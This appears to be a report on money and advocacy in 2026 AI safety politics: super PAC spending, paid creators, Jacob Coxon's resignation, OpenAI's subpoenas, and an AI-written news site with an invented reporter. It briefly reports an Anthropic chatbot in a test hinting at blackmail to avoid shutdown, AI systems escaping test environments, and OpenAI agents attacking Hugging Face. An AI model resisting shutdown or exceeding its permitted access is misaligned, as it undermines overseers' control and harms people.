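Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First Action to counter Leading the Future. Public First Action told Axios that it had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, a quarter of it in the previous ten days (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026), but no public record can confirm that total.

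Anthropic has given $40 million, twice the widely reported figure of $20 million. Anthropic (2026) announced the first $20 million in February, and Anthropic (2026) announced the second in July. According to the July statement, neither donation may be used to influence the election of any candidate, a condition the February announcement did not mention. On the day of the first gift, a Bloomberg Government headline, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), described it as money for candidates, which is wrong if the condition applied from the start.

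The figures are compatible with the condition. If Public First Action had raised $80 million by the end of June, including $20 million from Anthropic, it had $60 million from other donors. By the end of September it had passed about $24 million to its super PACs, which it could have done without using Anthropic's money. But the condition matters less than it seems to, because when one donor pays for a nonprofit's public education, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

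Anthropic's staff have also given directly to the super PACs, and those gifts are public. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave $1 million, Peter Lofgren, an engineer, gave just over $1 million, and Jan Leike, a safety researcher, gave $600,000 across the three committees. Donors who named Anthropic as their employer gave a total of about $3.4 million.

Citation Needed's *Public First* describes the network as "funded chiefly" by Anthropic, and reports that critics suspect the company of wanting rules that would help its business. Public First Action's own total implies that Anthropic had supplied only a quarter of the money by the end of June. The second gift may have raised its share to about 40%. Anthropic may well be the largest donor, but the public cannot identify who gave most of the rest. Those donors could include Anthropic's employees or investors, and people with no connection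 to the industry.

### Who outspent whom

AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to White's tracker (cited in Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The two networks account for about $64 million of that. The table's spending totals are from early December and cover money spent for or against candidates.

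| Committee | Network and role | Received | Spent on candidates | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Industry, lead committee | $75.5m | None | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans |
| Think Big | Industry, Democratic arm | At least $20m | $18.7m | Leading the Future |
| American Mission | Industry, Republican arm | At least $20m | $16.3m | Leading the Future |
| Building the Future | Industry, pro-data-centre arm | Not yet reported | $2.5m | Not yet reported |
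| Public First | Safety, lead committee | $4.9m | None | Staff of AI companies; Public First Action |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Safety, Democratic arm | $20.7m | $18.5m | Public First Action |
| Defending Our Values PAC | Safety, Republican arm | $8.4m | $7.9m | Public First Action |

The "received" column should not be added up, because the lead committees' money appears again in the party arms.

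The industry network spent $37.6 million on candidates and the safety network spent $26.4 million, a ratio of about 1.4 to 1. Excluding one race, the June Democratic primary for Congress in which Alex Bores ran, the ratio was about 2.6 to 1. Bores is a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of advanced AI. Public First's Democratic arm spent $15 million supporting him, and Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.2 million opposing him.

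Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so even that result is not a clear win for the industry. CNBC counted 25 primary winners among the 28 candidates that Leading the Future had backed at that point, but a committee that backs likely winners will have a good record whether or not its advertising works. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future's largest bet on a competitive general election race, the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina, failed. The committee has just over $20 million left.

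These totals support the claim that the industry's super PACs outspent their safety-minded opponents in this election, but not the broader claim that critics of AI always have less money. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) spent $46.2 million in 2025 alone, more than Leading the Future's network spent on candidates in the whole election cycle. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because more than half of FLI's spending was grants, many of them for purposes other than campaigning, and Build American AI's budget is unknown.

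The totals also don't show whether anyone is sincere. Brockman's donation is evidence that he wanted politicians who favour light regulation, but a committee's accounts would look the same whether he wanted them because he thinks that AI is safe, because he thinks that strict rules would let China win, or because he owns part of OpenAI.

### Whether any of the money was for a pause

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national set of rules that overrides the laws of individual states. Public First Action wants to keep state laws unless Congress passes something stronger. Anthropic's February announcement lists the priorities that the two share:

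- transparency about how AI companies manage risks
- a federal framework that does not weaken state protections
- export controls on AI chips
- targeted rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks

A company could meet all of these demands and keep training larger models as fast as it can. The chip controls are partly meant to keep America ahead in the AI race, which is nearly the opposite of what PauseAI wants. Public First Action's later projects have the same aims. *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes an attempt to win Republicans over to AI safeguards.

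The proposal closest to a pause is in Anthropic's July statement, which argues that governments should "have a way to slow or block the deployment" of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. This would stop a company from releasing a model that failed a safety test, whereas a pause would stop companies from developing such models.

None of the seven committees in the table lists a pause among its aims, so none of their $64 million counts as spending for a pause. Some donors may privately want a pause and see Public First as the closest available cause, but the candidates who benefited had not promised them one. The pause groups do not appear on these committees' donor lists, but this is weak evidence about their priorities. FLI is a charity, so it is not allowed to support or oppose candidates.

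### What lobbying registers add

Charities may lobby for laws. In the US, organisations that employ lobbyists report their lobbying spending in separate quarterly filings, rounded to the nearest $10,000. They list the bills and subjects they worked on, the lobbyists' names, and the chambers and agencies they contacted. They don't have to state which side they took, so an entry about "artificial intelligence" could refer to a request for a ban or for an exemption from one.

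Several things distort comparisons between FLI and a large AI company in these reports. The company's total covers all its lobbying, including on tax and competition law. If it hires outside lobbyists, they report fees that the company has already included in its own total, so adding the two counts those fees twice. Filers can also choose between the lobbying law's definition of lobbying and the tax code's, which cover different activities.

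Lobbying law favours companies over charities. A charity that chooses the tax authority's spending test may spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying, however rich it is, while a company has no limit. But advertisements that warn about superintelligence without mentioning legislation generally don't count as lobbying, and neither does most research. FLI can therefore report little lobbying and still run a large campaign.

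The European registers give more detail on funding and less on exact spending. In the EU's Transparency Register, organisations that represent commercial interests give their annual lobbying costs as a range. Those that don't, such as most charities, give their total budget and main sources of funding, so readers can't directly compare a charity's lobbying costs with a company's. In Germany, lobbyists report their spending in narrower steps of €10,000 and are also asked for their annual accounts and the papers they send to officials. Those papers are especially useful for judging the pause campaigns, because they show what an organisation asked a government to do.

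Britain's register is much weaker because it covers only consultants who lobby for clients. ControlAI's own staff can lobby members of parliament to restrict superintelligence without having to report their spending.

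## Press investigations of paid and coordinated advocacy

Tax returns and election filings record payments, but they seldom show what the recipient did in return or whether the audience knew about the money. Reporters can sometimes find out by interviewing the people involved or obtaining their emails. Readers then have to trust sources who are often anonymous, and some of the outlets that have investigated the AI safety movement are openly hostile to it.

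Stories about "coordinated" advocacy often fail to distinguish between publicity help, secret sponsorship and scripting. A publicist helps a speaker reach more people, and sincere people often hire one. A secret sponsor deceives the audience about who is behind a message, even if the speaker believes it. A scripted speaker delivers words the sponsor chose. Astroturfing requires deception about who runs or pays for a campaign, so hiring a publicist doesn't count, and neither does reading out an advertisement that names its sponsor.

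### The "doomer industrial complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued on X that somebody had manufactured the American public's distrust of AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes his target as a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of billionaires from the effective altruism movement. Sacks claims that donors made enormous grants, that the grants bought a publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI, and that the campaign frightened the public. His argument depends on all three claims, but the evidence for the second is weaker than for the first, and the evidence for the third is weaker still.

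The grants are real. Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the critic who also warned that extinction talk could radicalise young activists. She has mapped hundreds of organisations that favour strict regulation or a moratorium, and traces much of their money to Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of FTX. By her count, they have spent more than $1 billion on studying or reducing existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). She names Moskovitz's grant-maker, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), as "by far" the largest donor. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* gives a vaguer but roughly comparable figure of hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade.

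But the billion dollars includes technical research as well as advocacy, so donors have spent far less than that on campaigns. PauseAI's reported gifts since 2023 total about $800,000, less than a thousandth of that amount. Bankman-Fried's payments stopped when FTX collapsed in November 2022, four months before the first pause letter. Buterin has publicly objected to the political campaigns that his donation funds. All four donors are worried about AI, but they have not all funded the same response to it.

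The second claim, that the grants bought messages, is partly true. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson told Fortune that much of its work promotes scientific and technological progress, and that AI has great potential but poses unprecedented risks. "We support thoughtful nonpartisan work to help manage those risks," the spokesperson said. In this reply, the spokesperson defended the purpose of the grants but didn't dispute their size or specify how much of the money pays for communication. Roytburg adds that Open Philanthropy has mostly taken a technical approach, including funding safety research at OpenAI and Anthropic, while other groups in the movement lobby for regulation or a pause.

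Weiss-Blatt calls the movement "top down" rather than grassroots. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a newsletter about effective altruism, told Fortune that it is "more fragmented and less sinister" than she and Sacks claim. Adelstein is a supporter, so he is not neutral. The two descriptions are compatible, because a few donors can supply most of a movement's money while hundreds of recipients make their own decisions and disagree with one another. Weiss-Blatt's map shows that the groups use similar language and often share funders, but to show coordination she would need evidence that somebody told them what to say.

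Until recently, the donors aimed most of their persuasion at elite institutions rather than the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that they spent the past decade urging these institutions to take existential risk seriously, and that their grants created a supply of staff for AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. The newspaper describes social media videos as a change of strategy. At least up to 2025, the donors' work fits a lobbying operation better than the "global PR campaign" Sacks describes.

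Sacks's third claim is that the campaign created public fear, but his evidence is poor. He cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and he attributed the gap to "propaganda money". But China and the US differ in press freedom, recent economic growth, and much else that could affect how people feel about a new technology, so a single comparison between them cannot isolate the effect of some charities' spending.

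The rest of the poll makes his explanation less plausible. The figures match an Ipsos survey that Stanford University published in its 2025 AI Index. Optimism was about as low in Canada (40%) as in the United States and slightly lower in the Netherlands (36%), while in Indonesia (80%) it was almost as high as in China. The American figure had also risen by four percentage points since 2022, the period in which the pause campaigns began, when it should have fallen if the campaigns had turned Americans against AI.

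The public's worries about AI also mostly differ from the donors'. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. Seismic would have preferred the opposite result, which makes the finding more credible. Adelstein likewise says that people worry about "cheating, bias, job loss". Sacks could reply that talk of extinction makes people vaguely uneasy about AI, which they then express as worry about their jobs. That is possible, but he would need to show that people who saw more of the campaigns became more fearful than similar people who saw less.

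Sacks's argument fails mainly because the poll doesn't support it. He has interests of his own, as a venture capitalist who later launched an AI super PAC, but they are no more a reason to dismiss his argument than Moskovitz's billions are to dismiss a warning about AI.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who shares the donors' fears about AI and criticises the company's safety practices, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that safety advocates are not raising the alarm to help AI companies. But he thinks many of them risk being "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them. If he is right, the movement's ties to the industry have softened its message.

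### Grants for journalists and government fellows

Donors who care about AI risk also pay for journalism about it, mainly through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that gives reporting grants and pays stipends to fellows. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, an attack on the centre, says work the centre supported has appeared in the Los Angeles Times, NBC News, Bloomberg, the Guardian and Wired. The article accuses the centre's funders, among them "a Democratic megadonor's foundation", of steering newsrooms towards their cause.

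The Dossier is a partisan newsletter, so its concessions are more useful than its allegations. It admits that no public memo shows anyone giving orders to the reporters. Its theory is that a funder will get the coverage it wants without giving orders if it pays for a beat and picks sympathetic people to cover it.

Part of this is plausible, because funding can influence coverage without anyone altering a sentence. A newsroom that gets a reporter to cover AI for free will run more stories about AI than it otherwise would. A funder worried about catastrophe may choose applicants who share that worry, and reporters who want another grant may avoid annoying the funder.

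The usual safeguard in grant-funded journalism is a rule that funders may not choose stories, see drafts or ask for changes. The host newsroom's editors decide what to publish and are responsible for mistakes. The rule makes it hard for a donor to dictate a conclusion, but it doesn't much affect the choice of reporters and subjects, which the donor makes before any editor sees a draft. Checking for slant would require comparing funded reporters' stories with those of unfunded colleagues on the same beat. The figure in the newsletter's headline, a budget divided by a number of articles, doesn't show whether the stories are slanted.

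The Dossier also claims that readers have "no way of knowing" about the money. This is wrong for at least one of the outlets it names, because NBC News has stated in a reporter's online biography that the Tarbell Center supports his work. Few readers click on a biography, so a note on each article would be better, but an outlet that publishes its sponsor's name is not concealing it. The arrangement may be a conflict of interest for the newsroom, but it is not astroturfing, because a professional reporter does not pose as an ordinary member of the public.

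Policy fellowships raise a similar question about government. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The host office assigns a fellow's work and can ignore the advice, so it has the same kind of control as a newsroom. But voters see even less of a legislator's staff than readers see of a reporter, and an office short of technical knowledge may depend heavily on the one person who has it. The fellowships therefore probably buy more influence per dollar than the videos do. That influence has favoured regulation more than a pause, and Open Philanthropy is not known to have promoted a pause.

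Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money on both sides has polarised the field. She said policymakers now treat AI safety as something to embrace or resist, when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. The industry side has also tried to influence the press, and less openly. Tom's Hardware reported that a news site indirectly linked to Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC, had sent AI-generated interview requests in the name of a reporter the recipient could not trace.

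### Paid video creators

Charities now pay online creators as well as journalists. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) told The Philadelphia Inquirer that FLI had funded 30 projects since it launched a "digital media accelerator" in 2025. The accelerator's application form gives a planned budget of $100,000 a month. That would be $1.2 million a year, less than 3% of FLI's spending in 2025.

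FLI has been open about the scheme as a whole. It advertises for applicants and tells reporters how many projects it funds. But someone who sees a funded video on TikTok may not know about the grant, and it is unclear how many of the 30 projects disclose it to their audience. YouTube requires creators to declare paid promotion. American consumer law requires paid endorsers to reveal their connection to a seller, but regulators wrote those rules for products, and a video about the dangers of superintelligence doesn't sell one. A creator could probably take a grant without disclosing it and break no law.

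It is also unclear how much control FLI had over the content. Creators apply to FLI, so it can get videos it likes by choosing among their proposals, without writing anything. The videos that safety groups back vary enough to make a common script unlikely. Not all of them predict disaster. Some explain how researchers measure AI progress or show existing systems behaving in unexpected ways, and some of the creators post mostly about other subjects. But if creators left out FLI's name, those videos would have a hidden sponsor and would fit the description of astroturf, even if the creators wrote every word themselves.

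ControlAI pays to sponsor individual videos, which gives it a much larger audience than its own channel does. All the videos on its channel in 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total when the newspaper reported on them. One paid collaboration on YouTube got 1.6 million views, and a sponsored episode of the science show SciShow got 1.8 million. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, said the group was trying to close a "massive awareness gap".

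SciShow's Hank Green doesn't share the view of his sponsor, ControlAI. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes the opposing arguments seriously. In unsponsored videos on his personal channel, he has also interviewed critics of AI hype, Senator Bernie Sanders, and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence. ControlAI evidently paid for access to his audience, and his disagreement shows why a sponsored video is poor evidence of what its presenter believes.

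The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley sets the clearest condition on content. It supports experienced creators for eight weeks, and 60% of what they publish in that time has to be about AI's impact on society. The rule doesn't dictate their conclusions, and videos about workplace automation count towards the quota as well as videos about catastrophe. Janet Oganah, one of the dozen or so fellows, mainly discusses AI in terms of work and jobs. Most of the fellows were new to the vocabulary of AI safety, and eight weeks among people who fear extinction may well change what someone thinks, but training people in a cause in the hope of persuading them is ordinary advocacy.

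At the fellowship's closing event, speakers gave advice on reaching a wider audience. Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic in 2022 and founded the research group Palisade, told the creators to drop technical terms that outsiders don't understand. He says he tells strangers in bars and airports, "I think we might all die." Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, described a video about a test in which an Anthropic chatbot hinted at blackmailing someone to escape a shutdown. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper. It then got 10 million views.

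Spartz's story points to a source of exaggeration that investigations of funding tend to miss. Creators who earn money and status from views have a reason to choose the most frightening accurate detail, even if no charity sponsors them.

Team Human depends on creators far more than these schemes do. The Center for AI Safety helped launch it, but it is still unclear whether anyone paid the creators to join. The size of their audience isn't evidence either way, since creators with many followers take paid work and also support causes for free.

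The creators were willing to lend their names, but their reasons are hard to judge without knowing whether they were paid. If they volunteered, Team Human has persuaded a group of influential people to risk annoying their followers. If they were paid, the campaign is advertising if the payments were open and astroturf if they were secret, because it presents the creators as people who joined out of conviction. American charities must list in their tax returns the five highest-paid outside contractors who received more than $100,000, so large direct payments by the center in 2026 may become public in late 2027. Smaller payments, or payments through an agency, might never appear under the creators' names.

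### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The most widely read warning about AI so far came from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from vast amounts of data. He spent most of that time at OpenAI, where he worked on GPT-4o, and moved to Anthropic earlier in 2026.

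In his seven posts, Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Williamson (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, quotes the most famous line, that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. Coxon added, "This is not a marketing stunt."

Coxon had planned the announcement. Pearl (2026), in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, notes that he gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before posting his thread. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, reports that the Journal published its story just before 8 p.m. in New York. Within about a day, Coxon had also spoken to Axios, Time and Wired. An exclusive is a normal way to get a newspaper's attention, and someone about to accuse two of the world's most valuable companies has good reason to prepare.

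Fortune reporter Forlini (2026) wrote that the thread had more than 150 million views by 10 September. Three days later the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, put the total at 169 million, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's announcement that he was leaving OpenAI. X counts a view when a post appears on a user's screen and can count the same person more than once, so the number of people who read the thread is much lower.

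Forlini complained that Coxon didn't say what anyone should do about the danger. This matters for judging Coxon as a campaigner, because his thread gave a warning but didn't demand a pause. Campaigners for a slowdown could still use the thread as a premise, as they do with the 2023 statement on extinction.

#### Why it spread, and whether colleagues agreed

Coxon told Wired that the attention was "basically a question of timing". AI systems had recently escaped from several test environments. Obsolete, a journalist's newsletter, also cites the weeks of alarming news after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People in the industry had heard such warnings many times, but the recent events had just given the public a concrete reason to listen.

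Timing explains the reaction better than publicists' work does. Publicists can arrange an exclusive and book interviews, and both may have helped. But many well-funded organisations had hired communications staff and bought advertising without getting anywhere near this response. ControlAI's 8,000 views suggest that professional effort alone doesn't produce 150 million.

Coxon's colleagues publicly supported his central claim. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend), wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the probability above 10% "within the next decade". paddo shortened this to "this decade", which ends years earlier. Other colleagues called the thread "broadly accurate", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with more of it than he disputed.

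This support is strong evidence for Coxon's best-known sentence, which is about what AI developers believe, because a senior developer who confirms it is describing his own beliefs. It doesn't establish that the beliefs are true. Hubinger didn't endorse everything in the thread, either. Coxon had accused Anthropic of acting irresponsibly, whereas Hubinger wrote that the company is "trying its best", though it has no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Hubinger's ten-year horizon is also longer than Coxon's "end of the decade".

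Anthropic defended its conduct but did not dispute the danger. In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson says the company has always been open about AI's "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks". The company also pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow development or strengthen safeguards.

Some people suspected that Coxon's resignation was an advertisement for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. They reasoned that a product powerful enough to kill everyone must also be worth a great deal of money. Coxon told Axios that he would not profit from a higher valuation because he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, or became his to keep. If so, leaving also cost him money, which is some evidence that he was sincere. His statement doesn't cover any shares he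 might have earned in three years at OpenAI, but a thread that accused both companies of recklessness would have been an odd way to promote either.

#### The publicity firm

A more serious accusation is that Coxon was part of an organised campaign and hid it. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long worked towards human-level AI, made an early version of this accusation on 15 September in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026). He had at first accepted the story of a programmer who became frightened by his own work. He came to think that Coxon had feared AI for years, since before he joined the companies, and had chosen when to speak out with help from a network of effective altruists.

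Goertzel nevertheless grants that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". If Coxon held these views before he entered the industry, he is less likely to be faking them for the cameras. But holding them earlier would also weaken the case that he was a neutral insider converted by the evidence. Readers who gave his warning extra weight for that reason should give it somewhat less, though his knowledge of how the companies work is the same either way.

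On 24 September the technology publication Pirate Wires reported, citing two sources and an email, that a publicity firm called DEY. had been booking Jacob Coxon's interviews. Coxon had earlier denied on Fox News that he was working with third parties. Pirate Wires announced the story in a post on X, which SmokingJoe (2026) copied to the forum Free Republic as *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. According to Pirate Wires, DEY. represents many of the most prominent people in AI safety. One source with "direct knowledge" said the firm had also booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, timed to overlap with Coxon's announcement. Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for an international halt to AI development.

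Pirate Wires is unsympathetic to the movement. Its post calls the public reaction to Coxon a "panic", and readers cannot question its sources. But the claim about the bookings is specific, and journalists who arranged interviews with Coxon would know whether it was true, so several of them could easily expose a false story. DEY. therefore probably did some work for Coxon. The claim about Soares deserves more caution because Pirate Wires attributes it to only one source.

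If the bookings happened, Coxon's denial was at best misleading. How misleading depends on when DEY. started working for him and what he was asked. He might have gone on Fox News before the firm took him on, or understood "third parties" to mean campaign groups that had recruited him to resign. He might also have lied. Knowing the start date would rule out some of these explanations, but it remains unclear, as do Coxon's and DEY.'s accounts of their arrangement. If the source is right about Soares, somebody at DEY. knew about the resignation beforehand, which makes the first explanation harder to believe.

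The advance booking would also show limited coordination. A firm that learned the date from one client could have used it to get airtime for another, without either client directing the other. Publicists do this whenever they see a big story coming. The bookings alone don't show that Soares's institute, or a donor, planned the resignation with Coxon, which would be a different kind of coordination.

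Pirate Wires rightly argued that the public should know "who, exactly, is behind it". The most important fact still unknown about the case is who paid DEY. If Coxon hired the firm himself, or it worked for nothing, he had help with publicity and was not candid about it. If a campaign group or its donor paid while he presented himself as acting alone, he had an undisclosed sponsor, and the charge of astroturfing would be fair even though he was a real employee with real fears.

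There is much less reason to think that anyone scripted Coxon. His claims match what his colleagues say under their own names, and even Goertzel thinks he believes them. A publicist may have polished the wording, as publicists do for most people who appear on television. His lack of candour about DEY is a reason to check his other statements about himself, such as the one about his shares, against documents. It has little bearing on his claim about what AI developers believe, which Hubinger and others have independently confirmed.

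## Subpoenas and undisclosed campaigns against pause advocates

Reporters could not establish who paid for Jacob Coxon's publicity because they cannot force anyone to answer, as a party to a lawsuit sometimes can. In 2025 OpenAI used a court case to demand donor records from nonprofits that had criticised it, because it suspected that rich competitors were backing them. In 2026 journalists and a watchdog group linked the AI industry's main political network to covert campaigns, some of them aimed at people who want to slow AI down.

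### OpenAI's demands for donor records

A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or testify. In American civil cases, a party's lawyers can issue one without a judge's approval, so receiving one doesn't mean a court has found anything suspicious. The recipient can object, and a judge usually gets involved only if the recipient and the lawyers can't resolve the objection themselves.

OpenAI sent its subpoenas as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk, who had challenged the company's plan to restructure. Particle News counts at least seven nonprofits that received them. Of these, only Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, had taken part in the case, by filing a brief that supported some of Musk's arguments. The others included the San Francisco Foundation and the Midas Project, a small group that investigates AI companies. OpenAI suspected that a billionaire was secretly behind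 Encode and the Midas Project. Critics make the same allegation about pause groups, though neither of these two is a pause group.

The demands covered much more than Musk. According to The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, the Midas Project and its founder, Tyler Johnston, each received a 15-page subpoena. OpenAI asked for every source of the group's funding, with dates and amounts. The Decoder reported that it also asked for the group's communications with journalists and lawmakers. Encode's subpoena sought any documents about Musk's involvement in its founding, according to a San Francisco Standard report quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*. Others covered all communications that mentioned Musk, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg.

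OpenAI executive Jason Kwon defended the subpoenas as a normal part of the Musk case. He said that Encode had sided with Musk early on, that OpenAI wanted to find any conflicts of interest or ties to competitors, and that it was not suing Encode. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode supported. According to The Decoder, Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, told the San Francisco Standard that the critics "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them".

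The question is fair, and public tax returns don't answer it. OpenAI also had an argument for asking about every donor, since Musk's money could have arrived through an intermediary. But that doesn't explain why OpenAI needed records of a watchdog's conversations with lawmakers, which would mostly have shown it how its critics worked and whom they had persuaded.

The recipients called the demands intimidation. Some said that insurers had refused to cover them and that legal work had slowed them down. Some OpenAI employees publicly questioned the tactic. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said OpenAI seemed unable to believe that Encode was made up of "people who just, like, actually care about this".

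Nothing made public from the subpoenas has confirmed OpenAI's suspicion. Encode, the Midas Project and the San Francisco Foundation deny receiving money from Musk. According to Gizmodo's summary of the Standard's report, the documents about Musk and Meta that OpenAI wanted from Calvin do not exist. OpenAI has not published any evidence to the contrary, though it might not be free to publish everything it obtained. No court is known to have ruled that Musk funded these groups, or that the demands were abusive. The denials are largely untested, and they cover only Musk, not other possible donors with a stake in AI.

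### Official inquiries

No congressional committee or regulator is known to have completed an inquiry into who funds AI safety groups. The closest case concerns a separate movement against data centres. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that in June 2026 the House Energy and Commerce Committee told the White House it thought China was fuelling American opposition to data centres, and asked for further investigation. No public finding is known to have followed. Even a confirmed Chinese role would reveal little about the pause campaigns, since many people oppose a local data centre because of its noise or its effect on their electricity bills.

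China-linked accounts seem to have interfered in American arguments about AI. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company banned. Such accounts are not evidence of payments to American groups, because a foreign government can use fake accounts to amplify an argument without the knowledge of the people who sincerely make it.

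The FTX managers asked a court for records from the Center for AI Safety because they were trying to recover money for creditors, so their request was not such an inquiry either. They did not need to show that the center had done anything improper.

### Acutus and its invented reporter

The Wire by Acutus, a news site launched in December 2025, sent interview requests from a reporter named "Michael Chen", but Johnston could find no trace of him at the site. Johnston's investigation, described in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, began with an email in which "Chen" asked Calvin for comments on an AI bill in Tennessee. The email used loaded language and offered only a written interview. "Chen" had also approached PauseAI in February about an article on "escalating anti-AI radicalism", according to the group's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*.

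Johnston ran the email and all 94 of the site's articles through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text. Pangram classed the email and 69% of the articles as entirely AI-generated, another 28% as partly AI-generated, and only three articles as human-written. Such detectors can be wrong, so this result alone would not have been conclusive.

The site's code was much better evidence. Acutus sent every visitor's browser a file containing the tools its operators used, including a box for "AI Background Context", a button marked "Generate Story Draft" and references to an "AI interviewer". A database that anyone could open recorded how the operators produced each article. The median time between the first and last correction was 44 seconds, and publication followed about 10 seconds later. The site's automated reviewer marked 42 articles as needing revision, but the operators published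 them anyway.

Some of the people quoted were real, including Joseph Fuller, a Harvard Business School professor, who wrote that he had been pleased to share his thoughts with what he took to be a group of independent journalists. Another article could have seriously harmed John Sherman, an AI safety advocate. After Sherman suggested on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks of AI, Acutus named the clients of his separate video business and reported asking each of them whether it would keep working with him.

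#### From the site to Leading the Future

The code showed how the operators made the articles but not who they were, so Johnston looked at who was promoting the site. He found only four posts on X that linked to it, and Patrick Hynes, president of the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them. Many articles dealt with politics in and around New Hampshire, where Hynes is based. Others matched the interests of Novus's clients, and one quoted Hynes as an expert without mentioning any connection to the site. This evidence suggests that Novus ran Acutus but doesn't prove it. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) describes Novus as the most direct tie.

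The evidence connecting Novus to Leading the Future was weaker. Novus names as a client the Republican consultancy Targeted Victory, whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* describes a wider network of the consultancy's former staff who campaign against AI laws. But Targeted Victory has other clients and could have hired Novus for any of them. Only about 15% of the articles on Acutus were about AI. Johnston thought more than a third of all the articles read like paid advocacy for interests including drug makers, cryptocurrency firms and Republican Senate candidates. If money from Leading the Future reached the site, it was probably one of several sources of funding.

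Leading the Future replied in a post quoted by Obsolete, "We were not aware of this platform until we saw the article." It added that an outside vendor seemed to have used the platform without its knowledge, and that it had ended the vendor's contract. This amounts to an admission that one of its contractors used Acutus. It doesn't establish what the vendor used the site for, or whether Leading the Future ordered the articles or knew how the vendor worked.

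Johnston went further and suggested that "OpenAI's super PAC" appeared to be funding the site. Futurism called the evidence striking but "not a smoking gun", which is about right. Johnston has reasons to suspect OpenAI: it subpoenaed him, and he says an anonymous account run by the same political network has targeted him. These reasons hardly affect the evidence from the code, which other people could inspect for themselves, but they do call for more caution about his inferences beyond Novus.

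### The "Jonathan Doomer" account

Johnston and the journalist Taylor Lorenz connected two anonymous X accounts to Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future. One, "Doomers are dumb", mocked people who worry about AI. The other, "Jonathan Doomer", posed as one of those people in what looked like a false flag, an act disguised as the work of an opponent.

Two weeks before the attack on Sam Altman's home, the "Jonathan Doomer" account posted a picture of an assault rifle with the phrase "we don't call 911". Its other posts included predictions of an apocalypse within a year and boasts about mailing dryer lint to technology companies to clog the ventilation in their data centres. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that after the attack Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed inflammatory language from "doomers". There is no sign that the suspect had seen the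 account, or that Lehane knew who ran it.

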